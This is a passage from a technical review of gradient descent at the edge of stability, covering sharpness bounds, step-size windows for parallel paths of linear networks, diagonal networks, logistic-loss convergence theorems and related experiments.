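Under gradient flow with L > 2, the quantity a_h^(2−L) changes at the same rate, (L−2)r, for every path, so the differences between paths in this quantity stay constant. These differences can be very large when the weights are small, and a slightly larger initial weight is then enough for one path to dominate. For example, if two paths of depth 3 start at a = 0.01 and 0.009, their values of 1/a are 100 and 111.1. The difference is still 11.1 when the larger weight reaches 1, so the smaller weight is only about 0.083 and its path contributes 0.083³, or about 0.06% of the target. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice described this winner-takes-all behaviour in 2022.

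The resulting minimum is sharp. If the paths carry shares s_1, …, s_H of a mode, with sum σ, Kim and Lee show that the mode's sharpness is

L (s_1^(2−2/L) + ⋯ + s_H^(2−2/L))

For L > 2 the exponent is above 1, so this sum is largest when one path carries the whole mode and smallest when all shares are equal. An equal split among H paths multiplies the single-path sharpness by H^(2/L−1). With two paths, this factor is 0.79 at depth 3 and 0.54 at depth 20, and it approaches ½ as depth grows. At depth 2 the factor is 1, so splitting the mode does not change the sharpness.

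Kim and Lee derive the formula for aligned weights that are balanced within each path. The lower bound holds even without these assumptions. Applying Nar and Sastry's inequality to each path separately shows that every minimum of the network has a sharpness of at least H^(2/L−1)S₁.

### Two phases and the window between them

When η is below 2/S₁, the single-path minimum is stable and gradient descent ends near it, much like gradient flow. Above 2/S₁, training has two phases. At first, the weights are small, the curvature is low, and one path grows faster than the others, as before. As that path approaches the target, the sharpness rises past 2/η and the error starts to oscillate. The oscillation then moves part of the mode to the other paths until the sharpness is low enough for training to settle.

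The transfer happens because a finite step breaks the conservation law of gradient flow. With q = a^(2−L) and c = ηr, one step turns q into

q (q / (q − c))^(L−2)

for every path. The slope of this function is between 0 and 1 whenever the error is negative, so a step taken from below the target brings the paths' values of q closer together. The same holds for steps taken from slightly above the target. As with imbalance between layers, the effect is too small to matter unless the error persists.

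Equal paths can be stable only if η is below 2H^(1−2/L)/S₁. For L = 20, H = 2 and σ = 1, the single-path sharpness is 20 and the equal-split sharpness is about 10.7, so the window of step sizes runs from 0.1 to about 0.187. In Kim and Lee's simulations of this network, the sharpness converged to 2/η once the step size was above 0.1. A run that stops with sharpness exactly 2/η divides the mode as follows:

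| Step size | Share of the leading path | Share of the other path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.18 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.187 | 50% | 50% |

A larger step thus makes the split more even, but only the top of the window makes it fully even.

With several modes, the step size determines how many of them spread across more than one path. Mode i spreads only if η is above 2/S_i, but η must also stay below the upper limit for the largest mode. With two paths, a mode can therefore spread only if its singular value is at least 84% of the largest at depth 3, or 72% at depth 20. This minimum never falls below 71% at any depth, so modes much weaker than the largest stay in a single path at any usable step size.

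Kim and Lee saw a similar change in three-layer, two-path tanh networks. One path dominated when the step size was about half the classical limit, and the two paths became nearly equal when it was close to the ceiling.

### The return threshold

The second ceiling limits the step size in the first phase, when one path carries almost the whole mode and behaves like a single chain. A large step can move its weights far above the minimum, and the next step can then take them past zero. Kim and Lee define the return threshold as the largest step size at which this cannot happen from any starting weight between zero and the minimum. Above the minimum, a higher weight always leads to a lower next weight, so they only need to check the highest weight a step can reach. At the threshold, the next step from that weight lands exactly on zero, which gives one equation to solve numerically for each depth.

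| Depth | Threshold as a multiple of 2/S₁ | Threshold for σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 0.080 |

The depth-2 value, 1.598, is the step size above which weights can keep changing sign in Hofmann's analysis. Kim and Lee prove that the ratio in the middle column grows like log L. Their conclusion that depth raises the largest usable step size is true only relative to 2/S₁, because the step size itself falls with depth, as the last column shows.

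For L = 20 and H = 2, the return threshold of 0.29 is well above 0.187, so it does not narrow the window. The ceiling for equal paths rises with the number of paths, so the return threshold sets the window's upper limit instead when there are four or more paths at depth 20, or seven or more at depth 3.

Kim and Lee treat a change of sign as a failure that ends the redistribution. At odd depth, the output then moves away from the target. But at even depth, changing the sign of all L equal weights leaves their product unchanged, and gradient descent continues as it would from the positive weights. The return threshold is therefore stricter than necessary at even depths, including 20.

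They also suggest a possible reason for learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with a small step size and increasing it. A small step size would take the network safely through the phase with one dominant path, and a larger one would then spread the modes.

### Paths of unequal depth

If the paths have different depths L_h, the shallower path grows faster from small weights, and gradient flow favours it even when all paths start equal. The sharpness becomes the sum of L_h s_h^(2−2/L_h), and the flattest split is no longer equal. For depths 3 and 7 with σ = 1, the flattest split puts about 81% of the mode in the shallow path and has sharpness 2.67. Using the shallow path alone has sharpness 3, so only a narrow range of step sizes, from 0.67 to 0.75, makes that solution unstable while keeping the flattest split stable.

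Kim and Lee ran pairs of paths with depths 3, 5 and 7 at the step size where the flattest split is just stable. The shallower path took most of the mode at first, and the runs then converged to the flattest split.

They argue that a mode concentrated in a shallow path is sharper than the same mode in a deep path. For σ = 1, the deep path is sharper, because the sharpness of a single path then equals its depth. With one path of depth 3 and another of depth 7, the shallow path is sharper only if σ is below about 0.11. Large steps still spread the mode across paths in these experiments because splitting it gives a flatter solution than concentrating it in the shallow path.

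### What the proofs on parallel paths cover

The formulas for the sharpness and the return threshold are exact, but the account of how modes spread is partly heuristic. Kim and Lee prove that when the paths are nearly equal, the differences between them shrink over every two steps, provided that the sharpness stays within a constant times r² of 2/η. They take this condition from the theory of self-stabilisation rather than deriving it for their model. Under this condition, the error must change sign at each step.

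They also derive an approximate equation for the slow drift, in which redistribution stops once the sharpness falls to 2/η, but they do not prove how accurate it is. They also do not prove that a run with one dominant path ever comes close enough to equal paths for the local result to apply, and they show the whole process only in simulations.

### Weights that are not aligned

All of these theorems assume exact alignment, which gradient descent preserves, but small deviations from it may not decay. For the singular values 10 and 9.5 at depth 3, the curvature in the directions that tilt these two modes is 62.5, between S₁ = 64.6 and S₂ = 60.4. These directions become unstable at the balanced minimum when η exceeds 0.0320, although the second mode is stable up to 0.0331. Ghosh and colleagues' argument that oscillation can never occur in such directions, because they are orthogonal to the weights,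 holds only while the alignment is exact.

The first mode is already oscillating at this step size, so the stability of its orbit matters more than that of the minimum. With two layers, the orbit can be checked exactly. Let both layers be diag(a, √σ₂), where a alternates between the two points of the first mode's orbit and the second mode is at rest. Add small off-diagonal entries p and −s to the first layer, and s and −p to the second:

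W_1 = (a, p; −s, √σ₂) and W_2 = (a, s; −p, √σ₂)

where a semicolon separates the rows. To first order, one step multiplies the vector (p, s) by the matrix with rows

(1 − ηa², −ηa√σ₂) and (−ηa√σ₂, 1 − η(σ₂ − r))

where r = a² − σ₁. Over one cycle, the determinants of the two matrices multiply to

1 + κ(1 + ησ₁ + κ), with κ = η(σ₁ + σ₂) − 2

This is above 1 whenever η exceeds 2/(σ₁ + σ₂), so some misalignment must then grow. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues predicts oscillation in the first mode alone for η between 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₂, but in the full weight space that orbit is unstable in the upper part of this range. For σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.9, the range is 1 to 1.11, and the instability begins at 1.053.

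Misalignment can grow slowly. At η = 1.08 in this example, it grows by about 5% per cycle, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes roughly 1,400 steps to become large. A short run from an aligned start would not show this growth.

Most experiments on alignment have not addressed this question. The orthogonal initializations used by Ghosh and colleagues do not test the assumption because the layers are aligned from the beginning. They did test it with a Gaussian initialization of a three-layer network, setting the last layer to zero and scaling the other weights by 0.01. The leading output directions of each layer came to match the leading input directions of the next, and the oscillations continued.

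It is unclear whether this run reached the unstable range. It appears to use the same set-up as a neighbouring experiment, with singular values 10, 8 and 6 and a step size of 0.0166 on the unhalved loss, or 0.0332 here. Ghosh and colleagues report two oscillating modes in that experiment, but with these singular values the step size exceeds only the first mode's limit. The directions that tilt the first two modes are also stable up to 0.0356. A second singular value of 9.5 would fit the reported oscillations and make those directions unstable.

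MacDonald and Vidal's local theory describes all weights near the flattest minima, without assuming alignment. They prove that the flattest minima form a fibre bundle over a product of spheres, and that the sharpness curves upwards in every direction that leaves this set. The tilting directions are still stable at the step sizes their convergence theorem covers.

Farther away, we can no longer determine whether gradient descent converges by examining each mode separately, as the irregular convergence boundary in Liang and Montúfar's plots showed for two layers.

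## What changes with diagonal layers, random batches or logistic loss

Diagonal layers remove the alignment problem, because they have no singular vectors that could rotate. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own product of weights. With two layers, the prediction for an input x is

u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2 + ⋯ + u_dv_dx_d

which is linear regression with coefficients β_j = u_jv_j. The coordinates still interact, because they all contribute to the same prediction error. Theorists usually study these networks with fewer training samples than inputs. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly, and the step size can affect which one gradient descent finds. A common test is whether training recovers a sparse target, meaning one with only a few non-zero coefficients.

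### A limit on the coefficients

With n samples, the loss is half the mean squared error. At a minimum with zero loss, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of XDXᵀ/n, where each row of X is a sample and D is diagonal with entries u_j² + v_j². These entries are at least 2|β_j|. If m_j is the mean of input j over the training data, applying the matrix to a vector with equal entries shows that the sharpness is at least 2(m_1²|β_1| + ⋯ + m_d²|β_d|). A minimum can therefore be stable only if

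m_1²|β_1| + ⋯ + m_d²|β_d| ≤ 1/η

*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound of this kind to show that large steps can help sparse recovery. From large initial weights, gradient flow ends near the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is rarely sparse. A large step makes that solution unstable if the weighted sum of its coefficients' absolute values is too big, and solutions with a small sum of absolute values tend to be sparse. Nacson and colleagues prove that the stable solutions generalise well in a sparse regression problem.

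The bound above is vacuous unless the inputs have non-zero means. The result also assumes convergence, as Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*.

### Full batches and random batches

In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer diagonal network on 20 samples with 30 inputs, of which three mattered. When the inputs had mean zero and the initial weights were small, larger steps made full-batch gradient descent worse at recovering the target but improved stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of samples at each step.

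The imbalance between the layers explains the difference. Each coordinate follows the two-factor recursion, with the derivative g_j of the loss with respect to β_j in place of the error. One step therefore multiplies u_j² − v_j² by 1 − η²g_j². Even and colleagues start from u_j = √2α and v_j = 0, so every imbalance starts at 2α². Let 2a_j² be its size at the end of training. They prove that, apart from a small correction, a convergent run ends at the solution that gradient flow would reach if coordinate j started with a_j in place of α. When the a_j are small, this solution approximately minimises

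ln(1/a_1)|β_1| + ⋯ + ln(1/a_d)|β_d|

among all solutions that fit the data. If the a_j are equal, this is a multiple of the plain sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. If they differ, it penalises the coordinates whose imbalance shrank most. With α = 0.1, for example, every coordinate starts with a weight of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and a hundredfold drop in its imbalance doubles this weight to 4.6.

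Even and colleagues observed that the first few gradients largely determine which imbalances shrink. For standard Gaussian inputs and many samples, the full-batch gradient at β = 0 is close to minus the target. If the target has three coefficients equal to 1, the squared gradient is about 1 on those three coordinates and near 0 elsewhere. Full-batch training therefore penalises the coordinates it should keep. With one random sample per step, the expected squared gradient is 5 on the three relevant coordinates and 3 on the rest. The imbalances then shrink at similar rates, and the solution moves towards the sparse one.

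Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent both provably converge if the step size is below a constant divided by the product of the largest curvature in the data and a bound on the coefficients. Stochastic gradient descent can converge without shrinking its step size because the gradient of every batch is zero at a solution that fits all samples. The proof does not specify the constant or cover the edge of stability.

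Even and colleagues explain full-batch training with larger steps heuristically. Gradient descent first follows gradient flow towards the sparse solution. If that solution is too sharp, the relevant coefficients oscillate and drift towards zero, while the others hardly oscillate because their weights are tiny. In a run with 100 inputs, two of which were relevant, the sharpness eventually fell to just below 2/η.

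### A sparse target that is too sharp

Zhang and Karbasi (2024), in *Criteria and Bias of Parameterized Linear Regression under Edge of Stability Regime*, turn part of this account into a proof for two coordinates and one data point. The input is (1, x) and the output is μ, which we can take to be positive, so the loss is

½(u_1v_1 + xu_2v_2 − μ)²

The sparse target is β = (μ, 0). Each u_j starts at 2α and each v_j at zero, with α small.

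A minimum with coefficients β has sharpness of at least 2(|β_1| + x²|β_2|), with equality when both coordinates are balanced. The target is therefore stable only if ημ is below 1. If x is between −1 and 1, the flattest minimum is (0, μ/x), with sharpness 2|x|μ, so some minimum remains stable until η reaches 1/(|x|μ).

Zhang and Karbasi prove convergence in two regimes.

- **ημ below 1.** If the error changes sign at every step from some point on, the run converges at a linear rate. Its distance from the sparse target goes to zero with α.
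- **ημ slightly above 1.** The run also converges at a linear rate in the end, provided that η|x|μ is below 1 and α² is much smaller than ημ − 1. Its distance from the target is at most a constant times ημ − 1, and smaller initial weights do not remove it.

The second theorem requires ημ to be below 1.12, or below a stricter limit that depends on an unspecified constant. For larger steps, the paper shows that a run converges unless it diverges or becomes chaotic, again provided that η|x|μ is below 1.

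The stability condition makes the error in the second regime unavoidable. With μ = 1, x = ½ and η = 1.1, every stable solution has β_1 ≤ 0.82 and β_2 ≥ 0.36. Gradient descent first brings β_1 close to the period-two orbit of the two-factor model. Meanwhile β_2 grows, initially by about 5% every two steps, until the solution is flat enough for the oscillation to die out. In experiments, the length of this phase was proportional to ln(1/α).

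This example also reconciles the results on sparse recovery. With a single data point, a bound like that of Nacson and colleagues becomes |β_1| + x²|β_2| ≤ 1/η, which favours the second coordinate, while the target uses the first. Large steps favour small coefficients on inputs with large means, which helps only if the target has the same pattern.

Zhang and Karbasi conclude from experiments that a squared loss allows transient instability only with at least two coordinates, unequal inputs and a non-zero target. This is true only for starts like theirs, with small, nearly balanced weights. From such a start, a single coordinate moves directly toward its flattest minimum, so no flatter one is available. The run from (3, 0.34) in the first section also has only one coordinate, but it starts unbalanced and so passes through a transient instability.

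Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that training converges for diagonal networks of any depth above two layers, with either full or random batches. They also show that the step size η changes the effective starting weights by at most an amount proportional to η. But their proof requires small steps. For full-batch training with a fixed step and positive weights, their condition keeps the sharpness at the final minimum below one eighth of 2/η, so the theorem doesn't cover the step sizes at which full-batch training oscillates.

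### Logistic loss has no finite minimum on separable data

Changing the loss has a larger effect, even with a single layer. In classification, each sample has a label y_i of 1 or −1, and the logistic loss of a weight vector w is the average of

ln(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i))

The data are linearly separable if some w gives y_i w·x_i > 0 for every sample. Scaling up this w brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite w reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore has no minimum to overshoot, and the weights grow forever in a direction that separates the classes.

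With logistic loss, the curvature goes to zero as the loss does. The second derivative of ln(1 + e^(−z)) is always smaller than the function itself, so if all inputs have length at most 1, the sharpness is at most the loss. Once the loss falls to 1/η, the sharpness is at most half the stability threshold. With squared loss, by contrast, the flattest minimum has a fixed positive sharpness, which limits the usable step size.

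The slope of the logistic loss is also never steeper than 1, so one step moves w by at most η. Overshooting can raise the loss, but the overshoots cannot keep growing as they can in a quadratic model.

### How long the unstable phase lasts

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, turn these properties into a theorem for every constant step size. Classical theory allows steps up to 8 for inputs of length at most 1. Suppose that some unit vector separates the data with margin γ, meaning that y_i w·x_i is at least γ for all n samples, and that training starts at w = 0. If η is at least n and n is at least 3, the loss falls to 1/η within 60η/γ² steps. After that it never rises again, and k steps later it is at most

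(2 + ln²(γ²ηk)) / (γ²ηk)

A larger step thus prolongs the bound on the unstable phase but speeds up the stable phase. With a budget of T steps, the choice η = γ²T/120 guarantees that the unstable phase takes at most half the budget. For T of at least 120n/γ², the final loss is then at most

480 ln²(γ⁴T²) / (γ⁴T²)

or roughly 1/T². Wu and colleagues also construct a data set with two samples on which any run whose loss never rises has a loss of at least a constant divided by T. On these data, gradient descent with a constant step must pass through an unstable phase to achieve the faster rate.

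The proof measures the distance from w to a comparison point far out in the separating direction. The usual descent argument fails because the squared length of a large step outweighs the progress it makes. But on separable data, every step also makes progress in the separating direction. Moving the comparison point outwards by η/(2γ) makes this progress large enough to cancel the squared term for any step size.

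Wu and colleagues suspected that their bound on the length of the unstable phase was too large. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) replaces the bound's linear dependence on η with C(ln η)^p, for η above a threshold. C depends on the margin and the number of samples, while p depends on the margin and the rank of the data. With η = 1/ε, gradient descent then reaches loss ε in C ln^p(1/ε) steps, compared with roughly 1/√ε under the older theorem.

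For data of rank 2 or less, p is zero, so the bound does not depend on the step size. Crawshaw and Liu had already proved this in two dimensions. If the margin is at least 1/√2, no unstable phase occurs, because no two samples pull w in opposing directions.

In other cases p can be large. For ten samples of rank 3 with margin ½, Gong and Li's formulas give p = 10 and C ≈ 150,000. Their bound is smaller than that of Wu and colleagues only for step sizes above about 2 × 10¹⁹. The new theorem shows how the bound behaves for extremely large steps, but it is of little use for moderate ones. Gong and Li prove no lower bound, so the true exponent could be much smaller.

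### Self-stabilisation without a minimum

These proofs bound the loss without explaining what ends the oscillation. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, connect the convergence rates to self-stabilisation, in which oscillation pushes training towards lower curvature. They introduce the idea with the loss e^(−x)y², for which one step gives

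x′ = x + ηe^(−x)y² and y′ = (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y

The valley floor is the line y = 0, and the curvature across it is 2e^(−x). The oscillation in y grows while x is below ln η, but larger oscillations increase x faster, which flattens the valley. With η = 1.5 and a start at (0, 0.1), y grows to about 0.87 in four steps while x reaches 0.84, well past ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the oscillation then shrinks.

For separable classification, the valley floor is the direction with the largest margin. Tarmoun and colleagues measure drift along this direction because the surface of minima used in MacDonald and colleagues' local theory for squared loss doesn't exist here. In the unstable phase, w moves along this direction at a steady rate or faster, and the sharpness falls exponentially. After stabilisation, the oscillation across the valley first stops growing, then shrinks by a constant factor per step, and finally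 decays like a power of time as the curvature fades.

Tarmoun and colleagues verify their assumptions for logistic loss on samples in mirrored pairs, and for a similar symmetric problem with several classes. Their theorem does not allow arbitrarily large steps, unlike that of Wu and colleagues. Gradient descent must start close enough to the valley floor, and the oscillation must stay within a region where the Taylor expansion holds.

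The analysis also shows that large steps can leave w off the maximum-margin direction even when the loss is low. Late in training, most of the remaining curvature comes from the samples closest to the decision boundary. If these samples don't cover every direction across the valley, the curvature in the uncovered directions fades too fast for gradient descent to remove the oscillation completely. In one experiment, larger steps left a larger deviation from the maximum-margin direction. Because w keeps growing along the valley, the angle between w and that direction still goes to zero, but slowly.

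### Data that cannot be separated

If no w classifies every sample correctly and the inputs span the whole space, the logistic loss has a single, finite minimum. The stability threshold is then 2/λ again, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) found that steps above this threshold lead to period-two orbits, then longer cycles and chaos.

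Gradient descent can fail to converge from some starting points even when η is below 2/λ and the loss is convex. Meng and colleagues prove that with one input, it always converges for η up to 1/λ. For any larger step up to 2/λ, they construct a data set on which some runs approach a cycle. With two or more inputs, such data sets exist even for steps below 1/λ.

A cycle can arise when one sample is much larger than the others. Suppose there are 200 samples with input 1 and one with input −84, all with label 1. The minimum is at w ≈ 0.32, and 2/λ is about 8.25. With η = 7.84, a run from w = 0 approaches a cycle of three points, −0.09, 3.99 and 0.85, while a run started near 0.32 converges. The large sample pushes w to the left whenever w is clearly positive, but has almost no effect once w is negative. This change happens near w = 0, too far from the minimum to noticeably affect the curvature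 there. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) likewise describes the very large samples in such constructions as outliers that affect the gradient only in some places.

Such cycles may be uncommon in practice. Meng and colleagues ran gradient descent on two standard data sets, with 1,024 random starts for each step size, and saw no cycles when the step size was below 2/λ.

### Logistic loss with more than one layer

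All these results on logistic loss concern one-layer linear predictors, except for an extension by Wu and colleagues to wide two-layer networks. These networks are nonlinear but stay close to their linear approximation, and the required width depends on the step size. Tarmoun and colleagues leave deeper models to future work.

Other work on deep linear classifiers instead examines which direction training favours. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that fully connected linear networks approach the maximum-margin direction at every depth, whereas convolutional ones favour a different solution. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies diagonal networks with exponential loss, but only under gradient flow, so the step size plays no role.

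The large-step theorems rely on vanishing curvature and a bounded gradient, and only the first property carries over to deeper networks. If L equal weights have a large product P, the curvature is roughly the loss times LP^(2−2/L), which still vanishes as P grows because the loss falls exponentially with P. The gradient is no longer bounded, because the gradient for one layer contains the weights of the others.

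With two scalar layers u and v and one sample, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−uv)). With step size η, one gradient descent step multiplies u + v by 1 + ηs and u − v by 1 − ηs, where s = 1/(1 + e^(uv)). The sum therefore outgrows the difference in the long run, and the loss goes to zero at any step size unless u + v starts at exactly zero. But the loss can rise first. From (3, −2.9) with η = 5, it grows from 8.7 to about 4 × 10¹¹ in ten steps and is practically zero one step later. With a single layer, the loss on the same sample would fall at every step.

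## Experiments: does the sharpness stay near the threshold in linear networks?

A linear network can train at the edge of stability with squared loss. Cohen and colleagues give an example in an appendix to the paper that named the phenomenon. They trained a network of 20 linear layers, each 50 × 50, on 50 whitened Gaussian inputs. The target was a random linear map, and the initial weights were Gaussian with variance 1/50. At a range of step sizes, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it. The loss fell steadily apart from one brief blip in each run.

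The loss could probably keep falling because the target has 50 modes, so one direction can sit at the stability threshold while the network keeps learning in the others. A random 50 × 50 target has a largest singular value of roughly 14, which gives the flattest minimum a sharpness of about 20 × 14^1.9 ≈ 3,000. Cohen and colleagues leave out the ½ in the loss, which doubles this figure. If 2/η were below the sharpness of the flattest minimum, the largest mode could never converge and the loss would level off. The recorded losses show no sign of this, so the step sizes were probably below the limit set by the flattest minimum. Cohen and colleagues did not know whether the network would ever reach zero loss.

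This network also left the path of gradient flow before its sharpness reached 2/η, unlike the tanh networks in the same paper. So gradient flow does not always approximate gradient descent well on linear networks, even in the stable part of training.

A second test in that paper measured the curvature along the gradient over a distance of one step. In deep linear networks trained with η = 10⁻⁶, it stayed right at 2/η for four random seeds, with or without batch normalisation (a layer that standardises the activations). Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported much larger values without batch normalisation, but they had measured over a distance of 30 steps.

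Most of the other runs use smaller networks or simpler data. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) trained two-layer linear networks on one example, on random data and on images. Ghosh and colleagues used matrix targets, and Litman looked for the onset of oscillation in a two-layer network.

| Linear network | Data | Step size | Sharpness and loss |
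|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers (Cohen and colleagues) | 50 random inputs, linear target | Several | Sharpness stays at 2/η; loss keeps falling |
| 3 layers (Ghosh and colleagues) | Matrix target | Above the flattest-minimum limit | Sharpness oscillates around 2/η; loss falls in stages, then oscillates |
| Deep network (Ghosh and colleagues) | Matrix target | Below the limit | Sharpness levels off below 2/η |
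| 2 layers (Kalra and colleagues) | One example, target 2 | 0.5 to about 0.8 | Both oscillate for ever, with longer cycles and chaos at larger steps |
| 2 layers (Kalra and colleagues) | 5,000 random examples | Sweep | Sharpness shows period doubling |
| 2 layers (Kalra and colleagues) | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Sweep | Sharpness fluctuates irregularly over a band of values |
| 2 layers, 3 hidden units (Litman) | 200 samples, target of rank 3 | Just above 1/σ₁ | Period-two orbit that grows continuously from zero |

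The run in the second row partly resembles the one in the first. Its sharpness reached 2/η as soon as the network left its first saddle, when the network had not yet learned the smaller modes. The loss could therefore keep falling for a time, and the permanent oscillation became visible only afterwards.

### One example, four fixed points

With a single training example, the sharpness has nowhere to hide behind other modes. Kalra and colleagues study the two-factor model with a positive target y and explain the whole course of training from the fixed points of its recursion. In the notation used earlier, z is the output, r = z − y is the error and w is the sum of the squared weights. They use w as a stand-in for the sharpness, which it equals at every minimum. One step changes it by

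ηr(ηrw − 4z)

If the output is positive but below the target, r is negative and z is positive, so this change is always positive, which is progressive sharpening. If the output starts negative and the step is small, w falls instead. The run then approaches the saddle at the origin, slows down there, and sharpens once the output becomes positive. A single example reproduces the early drop, the plateau and the later rise that larger networks often show.

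The recursion has three isolated fixed points and a line of them:

| Fixed point | r | w | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minima | 0 | 2y or more | Stable if w is below 2/η |
| Origin | −y | 0 | Saddle |
| Sign flip below the target | −2/η | 4/η − 2y | Unstable |
| Sign flip above the target | 2/η | 4/η + 2y | Unstable |

At the last two points, every weight changes sign at each step, which leaves the output unchanged. The first of these two is the repelling point that organises the chaotic dynamics on Liang and Montúfar's convergence boundary.

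When η exceeds 1/y, no minimum is stable. Runs that stay bounded then approach the balanced weights between the origin and the upper sign-flip point, and oscillate there. For y = 2, Kalra and colleagues saw oscillation begin at η = 0.5, become chaotic through repeated period doublings as η increased, and turn into divergence at about η = 0.8. They call this the edge of stability, but under the definitions used here it is a permanent oscillation, because the loss oscillates along with the sharpness and has no lasting decrease. They list this as a limitation of the model, because larger networks can still converge in their stable directions.

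### Why width can remove the oscillation

Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington concluded that this model does not reach the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the width of the network and the scale of its weights.

The exact solution of the two-factor model makes their explanation precise. Runs cannot cross Liang and Montúfar's ellipsoid as long as the factor 1 + (ηr)² + (ηy)(ηr) is positive, which holds up to η = 2/|y|. Between 1/|y| and 2/|y|, runs that start inside the ellipsoid therefore remain bounded although no minimum is stable. If the output starts at zero, a start can be inside it at some step size in this range only if

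w < 3|y|

Otherwise training goes straight from convergence to divergence as the step size grows, with no permanent oscillation in between.

Suppose y = 2, the n hidden units start with standard Gaussian weights, and the output is divided by √n. Rescaling the weights to remove that division gives w ≈ 2√n, so the condition fails once n reaches about 9. Agarwala and colleagues studied networks scaled this way. Under the maximal update parameterisation, a scaling designed to let very wide networks keep learning features, w starts near 2 at any width, so the condition holds and arbitrarily wide networks can oscillate.

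On larger datasets, the form of the oscillation depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks for 10,000 steps at various step sizes. Random inputs gave clean period doubling, while CIFAR-10 images gave dense bands of sharpness values, with slow fluctuations over many steps. They link the bands to the spectrum of the data. In images, a few directions carry most of the variance, and the variances along the rest follow a power law. Random data with a power-law spectrum also produced bands. With random inputs and targets generated by another network, linear networks showed period doubling but nonlinear ones showed bands, so nonlinearity can also produce them.

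### Runs that never reach the threshold

Ghosh and colleagues found that the sharpness of a deep linear network rises to Lσ₁^(2−2/L) and stops. If 2/η is above that value, training never becomes unstable. For depth 3 and σ₁ = 10, the sharpness stops at about 65, so a step size of 0.02, whose threshold is 100, causes no instability. With σ₁ = 0.5, the sharpness stops at 1.2, and training stays stable until η reaches 1.7. An experimenter who chose a small target and ordinary step sizes would wrongly conclude that linear networks have no edge of stability.

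The rule holds when the initial weights are small and nearly balanced, as theirs are. The two-weight run from (3, 0.34) starts unbalanced and moves toward a minimum with sharpness 9.1, whereas the formula gives 2.

Cohen and colleagues note that the sharpness can also fail to reach the threshold in nonlinear networks, with shallow or wide networks and easy data. Their clearest example is a tanh network with one hidden layer, trained to fit 20 points on a Chebyshev polynomial. Under gradient flow, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5.

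Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar effect of dataset size. They trained a two-layer nonlinear network on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness stayed below the threshold with 100 or 200 images and reached it with more than 1,000. They also trained a convolutional network to reproduce a single picture. The sharpness stayed low when the picture was smooth and rose to the threshold when the picture had fine detail.

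Ghosh and colleagues suggest reading σ₁ as the strength of the strongest feature, so that simple tasks correspond to small σ₁. This is a reasonable analogy, but it does not predict how many images are needed, and they say that it does not fully explain mild sharpening. The initial weights also matter. In an experiment by Kalra and colleagues, a four-layer ReLU network reached the threshold when its initial weight variance was 0.5, but not when the variance was 2, even with the loss below 10⁻⁵.

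The effect of training length can be mistaken for an effect of the step size. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* describes three regimes for nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10, trained for 200,000 iterations with batches of 4,096 images. The final sharpness is below its initial value at the smallest step sizes, above it at medium ones, and proportional to 1/η at the largest. But 200,000 iterations at η = 10⁻⁷ cover only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time, and the loss barely changes. The runs with small step sizes coincide when plotted against η times the number of steps, so at least part of the first regime is early training.

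The two-weight network shows the same thing with nothing else going on. Start at (0.01, 0.01) and always stop after 1,000 steps:

| Step size | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 0.0046 | 0.50 |
| 0.007 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 up to nearly 1 | 2.00 |

As in the nonlinear sweep, the sharpness first falls and then rises as the step size increases, but the third regime of that sweep is missing. The final sharpness stays at 2 until η reaches 1, and above that the run does not converge.

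### Final sharpness in a ReLU network

Liang and Montúfar trained a ReLU network of depth three on two classes of CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, varying the step size η and starting every run from the same weights. After 5,000 iterations, the sharpness was close to 2/η at moderate step sizes. At larger ones, it jumped from one step size to the next and took almost every value below 2/η.

The results in the second group resemble the unpredictability near the critical step size that their two-factor theorem describes. In both cases, 2/η acts as an upper bound on the sharpness and little else is predictable. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because it varies the step size, while the theorem concerns the starting point.

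The first group has no counterpart in the two-factor model, which usually overshoots the threshold. In this respect the ReLU network behaves more like a product of four scalar weights, which can settle just below 2/η.

### Room between the sharp and the flat minima

Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons why linear networks oscillate where nonlinear ones escape. First, a linear network has no spurious local minima, so a large step cannot move the weights into a different valley. Second, researchers have often measured negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training in nonlinear networks, which would let an oscillating run escape.

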